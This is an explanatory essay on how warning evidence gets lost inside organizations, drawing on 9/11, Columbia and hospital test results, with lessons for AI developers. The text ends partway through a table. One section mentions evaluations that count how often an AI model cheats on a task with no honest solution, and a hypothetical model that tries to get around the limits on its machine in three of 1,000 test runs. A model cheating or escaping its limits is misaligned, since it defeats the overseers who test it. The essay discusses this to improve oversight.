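# Why warning evidence goes unread inside organizations, and what AI developers can learn from it

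## How a warning is supposed to reach a decision

Disaster investigators often find that someone inside the organization had already recorded the danger. In August 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks, intelligence analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden's followers might seize an airliner, but judged it unlikely. This account comes from *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on what the government could have foreseen.

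Scholars of military intelligence began studying this problem after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Sociologists came to it through industrial accidents, and the two groups have worked mostly separately. One sociologist, Barry Turner, reviewed 84 accident inquiries that the British government had published over eleven years. According to Choo's *Organizational disasters* (2008), Turner found that disasters had long "incubation periods" during which warning signs accumulated and people missed or misread them.

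### Warnings, decision makers and routes

Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, points out that US intelligence agencies have used the word "warning" inconsistently for decades. Grabo uses it strictly in *Anticipating Surprise*, a primer for intelligence analysts, where no warning exists until the policymaker has it and knows it. That is a good rule for analysts, whose job is unfinished until the policymaker has listened, but it works badly for studying failures because it excludes reports that never reached the policymaker.

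Here, a warning is a recorded observation that, correctly understood, raises the estimated chance of serious harm. It has to be recorded because a worry that nobody wrote down can't be traced. Its author doesn't have to understand what it means, so a technician who files a test result as routine can still have recorded a warning. Nor does the author have to predict harm. The aviation analysts thought a suicide hijacking improbable, but their paper would have given a reader who had never considered one reason to think it more likely.

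A decision maker is the person or body with authority to stop, delay or change the activity the warning concerns. The decision maker is often not the most senior person who reads the warning. A route is the sequence of people, documents and systems that a warning passes through from its author to a decision maker. Escalation means passing the warning to someone with more authority.

### Eight steps

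Suppose a man goes to a hospital emergency department after a fall, has a chest X-ray and goes home. The X-ray shows a small shadow on one lung. Eight things have to happen before anyone treats it.

The radiologist has to notice the shadow, which is easy to miss when the form asks about broken ribs. She has to record it in her report. Then somebody has to find the report after the patient has left and his presence no longer prompts anyone to check the result. This third step fails more often than an outsider might guess. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, a study at a 450-bed Australian teaching hospital, covered a month of reports on discharged emergency patients before the hospital introduced an electronic sign-off system. Of 1,654 reports, 487 had no written evidence that a clinician had acknowledged them. Some doctors may have read a report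 without signing anything, so 487 is an upper limit on the number of reports nobody opened.

Whoever does open the report has to understand that the shadow could be a tumour as well as an old scar. That doctor works in the emergency department and will probably never meet the patient again, so the report has to be passed on to the family doctor, who has to notice it in her inbox. In focus groups with 44 staff at two US Veterans Affairs facilities, reported in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, doctors described large numbers of alerts that had nothing to do with abnormal results, many of which they considered unnecessary. Once the family doctor has noticed the report, she has to weigh the chance of cancer against the cost, radiation and worry of a further scan, and then act.

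Acting on a warning can include deciding to do nothing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) counts a warning as well received even if decision makers dismiss it, as long as they take it seriously and dismiss it on its substance. To an outsider, though, a reasoned dismissal looks the same as neglect unless someone leaves a recorded reply, a written account of who decided what and why.

The length of the chain is a problem. If each of the eight steps succeeds nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, only about 43% of warnings (0.9 to the eighth power) get all the way through. For nine warnings in ten to get through, each step would have to work almost 99% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent (a short-staffed department will fail at several of them together) and two people may send the same warning by different paths. Large organizations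 also repeat the middle steps at every level of management, which lengthens the chain and takes time. Ikani cites the last messages about a Japanese attack, which arrived on the morning of December 7, 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action.

### The four breaks

A warning can fail in four ways, called breaks from here on.

Sometimes the evidence sat in a file or database, and no one opened it, searched for it or compared it with the other evidence. An unopened X-ray report is a common example.

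Sometimes a warning is not passed on. Suppose a bus driver notices that the brakes feel soft and writes this in the logbook. The logbook stays in the cab, and the mechanic services the bus on the usual date. The driver understands the danger, but nobody who can take the bus off the road knows about it.

A warning can also change on the way when someone summarizes it. Suppose a surveyor writes that a floor beam may be rotten and that he could not lift the boards to check. The estate agent's one-page summary for the buyer mentions "some wear to floor timbers". The agent may not have meant to mislead anyone, but the summary omits both the possibility of rot and the fact that nobody looked under the boards, so the buyer has no reason to ask for the full survey.

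Sometimes the decision maker received the warning and set it aside. Choo describes a case at Barings, a British merchant bank. In mid-1994 its internal auditors reported that one man in Singapore, Nick Leeson, was running both the trading desk and the office that processed the desk's trades, and they recommended splitting the two jobs. The chief executive of the investment banking group, the finance director, the head of treasury and risk, and the chief operating officer all saw the report. By February 1995 none of them had split the jobs, and unauthorized trading losses of about $1 billion had bankrupted the bank.

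The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* uses incentives to explain why competent people fail to act on warnings. An official who acts on a warning that proves false faces visible, personal consequences, while one who ignores a warning that proves true shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits a good deal of ordinary office life.

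Each break needs a different repair, but published figures often count them together. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* gives estimates that hospitals fail to follow up test results in 1% to 22.9% of inpatient admissions. These failures include results that nobody reviewed and results that a doctor reviewed but did not act on. A hospital that knows only its total cannot tell whether it needs to get more results reviewed or get doctors to act on the results they review.

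Other writers classify these failures differently. Ikani separates failures of analysis, process and political reception. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's summary of Turner's list, which has five items, including information that people never correctly assembled and information that fit no existing category. The four breaks draw heavily on these schemes. Their one real addition is to count a warning being altered in summary as a separate failure, because a manager who has read a softened version believes the warning has arrived. None of the schemes settles whether such failures are inevitable in complex organizations, as some theorists argue.

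"Unread" therefore has to include evidence that people saw but did not act on. The directors of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, had plenty of evidence before them. Choo cites a Senate investigation that counted more than a dozen red flags and found that the board had explicitly authorized many of the improper transactions. The directors had come to regard the practices as a normal part of Enron's business. In 2000, a trial by Merck, the maker of the arthritis drug Vioxx, found that heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among people on Vioxx as among those on a rival drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. That explanation was not absurd, since comparing two drugs cannot by itself rule it out. Comparing Vioxx with a placebo could test it, and a later trial that did so found twice the risk among patients on Vioxx.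 Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, four years after people at the company learned the first trial's figures. Edward Scolnick, while he was Merck's chief scientist, had told colleagues by e-mail that the cardiovascular risks "are clearly there".

### Signal and noise

The usual terms for the reader's side of the problem come from Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at RAND, a US policy research organization. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) credits her with the best-known account of why Pearl Harbor was a surprise. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she used "signals" for the evidence that pointed to the coming attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it.

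The 9/11 Commission notes that in late 1941 American officials had excellent intelligence that Japan was about to attack somewhere, and that they thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Intercepted messages also showed Japanese interest in Hawaii, but they were mixed in with many others that pointed elsewhere. Wohlstetter argued that a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before the event and becomes "crystal clear" only afterward.

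Noise can cause an organization to miss real warnings even when its readers are good at their jobs. In an invented case, a reader receives 10,000 threat reports, ten of them real. She flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. Her superior receives about 509 flagged reports, of which fewer than one in fifty are real. A superior who stops taking her flags seriously is making an understandable mistake. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator before September 11, told the Commission that terrorist threat warnings numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands. At that scale, every organization has to triage reports, which means deciding which ones people examine first, or at all.

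Waiting for a clear signal is also unreliable. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners who count on an unmistakable warning gain a false sense of security.

### Hindsight, and a rule for reading old warnings

Baruch Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him as a doctoral student in Jerusalem. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. His experiments appeared in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

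Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. Students who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Fischhoff asked students who had also read that the British won to judge from the passage, and they put it at 57.2%.

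That was the largest shift he found. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points and at least 3.6. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students in one class rated its relevance 4.28 when they were given no outcome, 5.78 when they had read of a British victory and 4.11 when they had read of a Gurkha one. This classroom result reproduces Wohlstetter's observation about signals.

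In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. This instruction barely helped, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. That task resembles an investigator's job of working out what somebody else could have seen.

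Attempts to replicate this paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the original result. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and real settings over fifty years, so the evidence that it exists does not depend on these three attempts. The size of the effect is less certain, and ten points is best read as one laboratory's figure.

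The cases that follow should be judged by what the reader of the warning knew that day, which is much the same test the 9/11 Commission set itself. Trying to ignore a known outcome did little to help Fischhoff's students, so this test requires dated documents that show what the warning said in full, what else the reader had received that week, and how likely the author thought the harm was.

The rule excuses only part of what the aviation analysts did in 1999. They based their judgment on the fact that a suicide hijacking would leave no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. That reasoning was sound if al Qaeda wanted to bargain. But that assumption could have been checked at the time, and the Commission found that the CIA had written no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios.

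### The records an AI company keeps

In a company that develops AI models, warnings mostly turn up in three kinds of record.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers write a set of tasks, run the model on each one, often many times, and score the results by a fixed rule. To test ability, they might give the model software with a hidden security flaw and see whether it can break in. To test tendency, they might set a task that has no honest solution and count how often the model cheats.

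A red-team report is written by people who tried to make a model misbehave or find its weaknesses. The name comes from exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors or outside specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. They follow their own hunches more than a script, so their reports tend to be harder to summarize as a number.

Both are based on transcripts. A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test or task. It includes the model's instructions, its replies, the commands it ran and their output, and often its written intermediate reasoning. The transcript of one long task can fill hundreds of pages, and one evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. Staff read a sample and often use another AI model to sort the rest.

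The company's own evaluation teams produce most of the test results, and outside testers, including government institutes, add some. The researchers who train the model use the findings to correct it. Engineers use them to build filters and monitoring, and other staff use them to write the safety report that many companies publish with a new model. Senior executives or a committee usually decide whether to release, delay or restrict the model, and they work largely from summaries. If testers run a model 1,000 times and in three runs it tries to get around the limits on the machine it is working on, the score is 99.7%, and the committee's slide may be marked "passed". The details of what the model did in those three runs are in the transcripts.

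## The September 11 attacks: reports that were never put together

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, bin Laden's organization, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. By then, at least three relevant warnings had reached FBI headquarters. In July, an agent in Arizona had written a memo about bin Laden supporters at aviation schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who was learning to fly a Boeing 747. Later that month, FBI analysts had worked out that two al Qaeda men, whom the CIA had first tracked in January 2000, had entered the United States.

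Hill (2002), staff director of the congressional inquiry into the attacks, pointed out in her statement *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication* that all three matters were in the same section of FBI headquarters in late August 2001. Apparently nobody there considered them together.

Most of what follows comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006). An earlier release, in 2005, left out the Moussaoui chapter because his trial was still going on.

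### The Phoenix memo

In a memo dated July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, a counterterrorism agent in the FBI's Phoenix office, reported an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" at civil aviation colleges in Arizona. He suspected that bin Laden was sending students there. He described investigations of four men and listed seven associates of one of them. That man had a picture of bin Laden on his wall and had told Williams that the US government and military were legitimate targets.

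Williams asked headquarters to consider listing such colleges, having field offices contact them, asking other intelligence agencies for supporting information, and seeking access to students' visa records. He was thinking of bombs and sabotage, not suicide pilots. He marked the memo "routine" because he knew of no specific threat. He expected an answer to take a couple of months.

Much of the failure came from the FBI's computer system. The Phoenix office did not upload the memo until July 27. The memo had eight addressees, six at headquarters and two in New York, but the system alerted only the person assigned the "lead", the FBI's term for a request for action. The others had to search for their own names, which FBI staff did not regularly do. On July 30 an assistant assigned the lead to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit. According to Hill, the assistant seems to have picked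 her because hers was the first non-supervisory name on the list.

The first analyst thought the memo belonged to the bin Laden unit, and an analyst there agreed to take it. On August 7 the first analyst closed the lead with a note that included the words "no action at this time". Her unit chief wanted leads closed promptly, and she knew the research would take a while. The second analyst stuck a to-do list on her copy and e-mailed the memo to a colleague in another field office, who read it but didn't answer. The second analyst then turned to other work and had not returned to the memo by September 11.

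Of the eight addressees, only the two analysts and an agent in New York had read the memo by then. The agent thought the link to bin Laden was tenuous but did not tell Williams. The acting head of the bin Laden unit heard a short oral description and agreed that some research should come first. The Justice Department's inspector general found that no supervisor at headquarters had read the memo.

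The readers' doubts were reasonable given what they knew. Thousands of Middle Eastern men trained at American flight schools, which were cheap and good, and most of the people Williams named were only under preliminary investigation. The bin Laden unit was also handling dozens of leads a day from the bombing of the American warship USS *Cole* in Yemen the previous October.

The analysts who handled Williams's memo did not know about two earlier episodes in the FBI's own files that they could have compared it with. In 1998 the chief pilot of the Oklahoma City office reported large numbers of Middle Eastern men at local flight schools and wondered whether this was connected to terrorism. His report went into a file on weapons of mass destruction. In 1999 headquarters asked 24 field offices to look into aviation students whom another terrorist group was reportedly sending, but Hill found that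 the offices had done little or nothing. The analysts worried that Williams's visa proposal amounted to racial profiling, but they did not ask a lawyer. They also did not know that the FBI had asked the immigration service for similar data less than two years earlier.

The main failure was that nobody passed the memo to someone who could assign staff to it. Nobody had looked for the older reports either. The inspector general would not say that better handling would have uncovered the plot, but Hill found one direct connection between the memo and the hijackers. After the attacks, the FBI came to believe that a man named in the memo had trained alongside Hani Hanjour, who flew the plane that hit the Pentagon.

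### Zacarias Moussaoui

On August 15, 2001, a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis phoned the FBI about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui, who had paid more than $8,000 in cash for time in a 747 simulator. Moussaoui had no pilot's license and said he only wanted to learn to take off and land. The next day, FBI agent Harry Samit and immigration officers detained him for overstaying his permitted visit, mainly to stop the lessons. Samit wrote a 26-page report, which went into the computer system on August 20. He called the case urgent and wrote that Moussaoui was an extremist whose plan involved this type of aircraft.

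Samit's office wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. A criminal warrant required probable cause that the search would find evidence of a crime. A warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), issued by a special court, required probable cause that Moussaoui was acting for a "foreign power", which could be a terrorist group. On August 22 the FBI's Paris office relayed French information that Moussaoui had recruited a man to fight in Chechnya for a rebel leader, Ibn Khattab.

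The headquarters supervisor on the case replied that the foreign power had to be "recognized", by which he meant that the government had already named it before the special court. The government had not named Khattab's rebels there, but the law did not require this. One FBI lawyer later told the inspector general that in theory "anything could be a foreign power", though in practice it had not worked that way.

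The Minneapolis office persisted, asking headquarters in a message dated August 24 to obtain the warrant (Samit, 2001). The message was marked "immediate", the FBI's most urgent grade, and came with a six-page summary of the evidence. The headquarters supervisor edited the summary, and the Minneapolis supervisor objected in writing to several of the changes.

| Minneapolis's draft | Headquarters' edit |
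|---|---|
| A witness called Moussaoui "the dangerous one" | The witness "described him as being dangerous" |
| Moussaoui was "preparing himself to fight" | He and a friend "train together in defensive tactics" |
| Asked if he had heard Moussaoui plan to kill those who harm Muslims, the friend admitted he "may have heard him do so" | Moussaoui "may have such a plan", but the friend is not certain |
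| A CIA employee linked Khattab to bin Laden | Removed, to go back in if a lawyer accepted the argument |

The headquarters supervisor restored some wording and defended the other edits as more concise. A busy person might have made any one of these small edits innocently, but together they turned a witness's specific alarm into a general description.

Between August 22 and 27 he also consulted three FBI lawyers in turn, but gave none of them the documents. After hearing an oral account, all three said the link to a foreign power was too weak. The third did not know that he had already asked two of her colleagues, or that a long written report existed. When she read the report months later, she said it would not have changed her advice, so the use of an oral summary may not have affected the legal conclusion.

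The Phoenix memo might have made a difference to the Moussaoui case. On August 22 the headquarters analyst on the case searched the computer system for Khattab's name and found the memo, because Williams happened to have mentioned him in it. She printed it but showed it to nobody, and later did not remember reading it. Two of the three lawyers told the inspector general that if they had seen the memo, they would have taken the case to the Justice Department's intelligence lawyers. One also remembered asking whether the FBI had any sign that someone was sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told no. The supervisor could not recall the question, and the analyst said it had never come up.

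Attempts to escalate the case failed. On August 27 the Minneapolis supervisor noted that he had told headquarters he wanted to keep Moussaoui from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. His counterpart there denied hearing this before the attacks. The supervisor's notes are dated, which guards against hindsight, but they come from one side of the dispute. The chief of the international terrorism section got a "heads up" of about 20 seconds, one of 10 to 15 he received in a typical week. He was told to expect a call from Minneapolis, but it never came.

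In late August, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was briefed on the case by his staff under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's business. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI's acting director learned of the arrest only on September 11.

The warning was changed when it was summarized, and then the people who received it set it aside. The inspector general found no intentional misconduct and concluded that probable cause had not been clear, so refusing the warrant was at least defensible. The message that headquarters sent to six other agencies on September 4 is harder to defend, because it set out the facts of the case but left out Samit's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack an airplane. Headquarters did not need a warrant to tell the aviation authorities what Samit believed. Hours after the attacks, the FBI applied for a criminal warrant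 and got it.

### The cables on Mihdhar and Hazmi

The third warning began in late 1999, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, picked up travel plans involving men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Working-level intelligence officials knew little more, but they suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname in its own database, but it regarded such research as something to do on request, and according to the 9/11 Commission no one asked.

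In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and learned that he held a US visa. He and his companions then flew to Bangkok and disappeared. On January 12 and 14, the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officers were still tracking the men. The Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them after Bangkok. On January 15 Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

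That same month, staff drafted a report to give the FBI the visa details. A CIA cable, which the inspector general later examined, wrongly stated that the FBI already had them, so anyone who read it had good reason to think they had been sent.

In early March the CIA's office in Bangkok sent a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. Nobody told the FBI, and nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist, which would have alerted visa and border officials.

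The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* found that between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the travel of two al Qaeda members. This is often repeated as a claim that 50 to 60 people read the cables, but they did not necessarily all know that the men were in California, since no cable mentioned the Los Angeles flight until March. Still, the information was not confined to one careless officer, and with so many readers, each could suppose that somebody else had dealt with it.

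James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, likewise told the Commission that responsibility lay with everyone involved. Cofer Black, who headed the agency's Counterterrorist Center, remembered the operation as one of many, "considered interesting, but not heavy water yet", which is probably how it looked in January 2000.

In January 2001, a year after the Kuala Lumpur meeting, an informant identified a man photographed there as Khallad, a planner of the *Cole* bombing. This showed that Mihdhar was an associate of someone who had helped kill American sailors, but the CIA did not resume the search for him or tell the FBI about the identification. In May a CIA official reread the old cables, including those on the visa and the Los Angeles flight, but also did not tell the FBI.

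An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA finally connected the reports, after a colleague asked her to go through the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. She started on July 24, 2001, and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa that day. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight, and the next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on July 4. Both names went onto the watchlist on August 24, nineteen months after the men first entered the country.

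In 2000 CIA staff did not pass the warning on, and for most of the following year nobody looked at it. One motivated reader, working part-time, then found it in less than a month. The Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have stopped the attacks, because al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to enter the country, and neither of the two men was a pilot. But following them might have led to other members of the plot.

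### The "wall"

The FBI's search for Mihdhar started late and then ran into what staff called "the wall", the separation between intelligence and criminal investigations. The wall grew out of a reasonable worry that prosecutors might use FISA warrants, which do not require evidence of an ordinary crime, to get around the stricter rules for criminal searches. Courts had therefore held that foreign intelligence must be the "primary purpose" of FISA surveillance. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures on how FBI intelligence investigators should deal with the department's criminal prosecutors.

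Those procedures regulated contact with prosecutors but did not forbid it, and they did not cover information shared between FBI agents. In practice, staff came to treat intelligence agents and criminal agents as if the law had put them in separate organizations. They had more reason for caution after the special court learned of errors in FBI applications and added requirements of its own, and the Justice Department opened an internal investigation of the errors. Employees could now expect trouble for sharing too much but faced no obvious risk for sharing too little. Here, a safeguard for civil liberties produced the lopsided incentive that The Cipher Brief describes.

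On June 11, 2001, an FBI headquarters analyst and a CIA analyst met the New York agents working on the criminal investigation of the *Cole* bombing. The FBI analyst showed them three photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked who the men were and why anyone had followed them. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports on the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but she didn't mention them because they were marked not to be shared with criminal investigators without permission. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He believed he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information, and he did not volunteer any. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa.

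In late August one of the *Cole* agents saw the request to find Mihdhar and asked to join the search. The headquarters analyst told him that he could not because he was a criminal investigator, and that he should destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die", and she answered that she had not made the rules. In fact, the rules allowed him to join the search, because the *Cole* case was already open and covered Mihdhar, and the NSA had approved passing its information to him.

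Headquarters sent the request to the FBI's New York office, where a supervisor passed it to an intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The request was marked "routine", which gave him 30 days. The two hijackers had been using their real names. The agent checked New York records and a hotel, and on September 11 he sent a request to the Los Angeles office.

The wall also affected the Moussaoui case. Because the Minneapolis office had opened it as an intelligence investigation, Samit told the local prosecutor's office that he could not discuss it without approval from Washington. On August 6, however, the deputy attorney general had reminded the FBI that it had to notify the Criminal Division whenever there was a reasonable indication of a crime. The Minneapolis supervisor faxed that memo to headquarters. According to his notes, headquarters replied that it did not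 see a federal crime. The prosecutor on duty the night of the arrest later told the inspector general that he had thought there was enough evidence for a criminal warrant.

### Ten lost opportunities, and one month that went better

The 9/11 Commission listed ten "operational opportunities" that the CIA and FBI lost between January 2000 and August 2001. Seven concern Mihdhar and Hazmi, beginning with the CIA's failure to watchlist Mihdhar or plan how to follow him across borders, and ending with the FBI's failure to give the final search enough people and priority. Another concerns how FBI headquarters handled the Moussaoui case. The last two are failures to combine reports. In August 2001, the CIA did not connect a planner known as "Mukhtar" with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the architect of the attacks. Neither agency connected Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui with the general reports of an imminent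 attack.

The Phoenix memo is not on the list, which seems right because acting on it would have taken months of research, while most of the listed failures were failures to make a phone call or file a form. In five of the ten, one agency didn't tell another what it knew. But like any list drawn up afterward, this one leaves out everything else the same officials were reading.

The Commission could also compare the agencies with their own earlier success, which was a better standard than hindsight. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. For several weeks the FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, passed information freely. Local police and airport managers received intelligence they had never seen. Ressam's arrest dominated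 the television news for a week.

Officials were at least as worried in the summer of 2001. Tenet said "the system was blinking red", and the president's daily intelligence briefings carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden between January 20 and September 10. Little of this reached the people who might have used it. On July 5 the White House counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, briefed officials from the domestic agencies, who understood that they could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could pass on but never received one. Investigators later found that few of the FBI agents they interviewed from offices outside New York had heard that anything was unusual.

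The Commission attributed the difference largely to publicity. In December 1999 everyone knew the name and face of an actual terrorist, and people were already nervous about computers failing at the new year. By 2001 the threat was secret again. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two periods, which also differed in other ways. An arrest had set off the 1999 alarm, while most of the 2001 reports that named a place named one overseas.

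The FBI made an arrest in 2001 as well. According to the Minneapolis supervisor's notes, headquarters told him that a year or a year and a half earlier "we could have rammed this through". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to the inspector general that around the millennium the special court had approved many warrants in less than a month. The warrant process could move quickly when senior officials pushed for it, but in August 2001 none of them knew that a request needed their support.

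### The reforms, and Christmas Day 2009

Some of the FBI's fixes were small and specific. The inspector general reported that the head of its international terrorism section ordered staff to assign leads to supervisors, not only to analysts. Hill told Congress that a lead like the Phoenix memo now had to go up to the section chief. She also said the FBI had found 68,000 unassigned counterterrorism leads in its system, dating back to 1995, and could not tell how many had already been handled.

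Congress made the larger changes. In October 2001 it loosened the FISA test to require only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, which removed most of the legal basis for the wall. In 2004 it created a director of national intelligence and wrote into law the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts would bring together reports from every agency.

The new arrangements failed a serious test on December 25, 2009. As Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam approached Detroit, a young Nigerian named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear. It burned without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen.

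The embassy reported the father's warning within days, and it reached the Counterterrorism Center. Staff there entered the son's name in the central database of suspected terrorists but did not add him to the shorter watchlist used to screen passengers, and the State Department did not revoke his visa. Other agencies had partial information about a Nigerian whom al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing for an attack.

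The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a summary published in May 2010, counted 14 points of failure. Several resembled failures from 2001. A CIA office searched the name too narrowly to find the important reports. The CIA held back other reporting until after the attempt. Some FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports on their computers. Analysts at both the CIA and the Counterterrorism Center had relevant information but did not connect it. They had concentrated on threats to Americans in Yemen and paid less attention to a possible attack on the United States itself, much as officials in the summer of 2001 had focused on threats overseas.

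The committee also found that no single agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, although Congress had set up the Counterterrorism Center largely for that purpose. The reforms had made it much easier for agencies to get each other's reports, but had done less to establish who had to search for the ones that matched. Giving analysts more to read could not by itself make anyone responsible for that search. In 2010 the center set up teams whose only job was to pursue incomplete leads like the father's.

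## The Columbia shuttle: image requests that the mission's managers did not see

On January 17, 2003, the day after the space shuttle Columbia took off on a 16-day science mission, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw a large piece of debris hit the left wing. Unlike the Phoenix memo, this warning spread quickly. By the end of the day, hundreds of people at NASA had a video clip of the strike, and a team of specialists was forming to analyze it. The team wanted a photograph of the wing but never got one. On February 1, Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, and its seven astronauts died.

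The debris was foam insulation from the large fuel tank attached to the shuttle at liftoff. The foam kept the tank's liquid hydrogen and oxygen cold. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece came off the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam near the point where the tank and the shuttle joined. In a case study, NASA (2011) put the piece at 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and its speed relative to the shuttle at more than 400 miles an hour. It broke through the front edge of the wing, which was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material. During re-entry, very hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

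This finding comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Most of the day-by-day detail below is from the part titled *Decision-making during the flight*.

### Three requests in six days

None of the launch cameras had a clear view of the point of impact, and one had been out of focus. So on January 17 Bob Page, who chaired the group of photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting military pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale had a top secret clearance, knew the procedure and agreed to look into it.

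Other managers had already made up their minds. That same afternoon, before any analysis had started, a senior manager at the NASA contractor United Space Alliance told the mission's engineering support room that nobody would work on the debris problem over the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway. They were part of what became the Debris Assessment Team, whose co-chairs were Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance.

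By Monday the team had agreed that it needed pictures, and on Tuesday, January 21, two more requests went out. Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager with employees on the team, phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. Austin then phoned the Defense Department to ask what it would take to get images. Late in the afternoon Rocha e-mailed Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate, to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He warned that without better images, the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

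The Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, was the decision maker. A proper request would have gone through the engineering support room to her team, and then to the flight controller who dealt with the military. None of the three requests took this route. Rocha's team sent its request through his own department, largely because nobody from the support room or Ham's team had taken part in its work. As a result, shuttle managers later regarded the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

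On Wednesday morning Hale asked a Defense Department representative to start planning for the pictures, and the military began identifying telescopes and other equipment that could take them. Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done. NASA cancelled the request at 8:30, within 90 minutes of making it.

The board reconstructed what probably happened in between. Ham asked Austin who wanted the images, and he described his call with White, who had passed on his employees' concerns. She also asked four other managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and she told several people that nobody had one, but she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. She later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted images. That may be true, but Austin's answer gave her a reason to ask.

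Rocha heard that day that the shuttle's managers were not requesting outside help. His team took this as a refusal of its own request, but it was partly an answer to Hale's. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his readers of the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. "Yes, it's that serious," he added. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

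The board counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

| Date | Missed opportunity |
|---|---|
| January 19 | Rocha asks by e-mail whether the crew will inspect the wing. Nobody answers. |
| January 21 | Nobody asks astronaut David Brown for the rest of his film of the tank falling away. He had sent down 35 seconds of it. |
| January 21 | Staff from NASA headquarters and the government's satellite imagery agency discuss a possible request at an unrelated meeting, then do nothing. |
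| January 22 | Hale asks the military to start planning, but through the wrong contact and without Ham's permission. |
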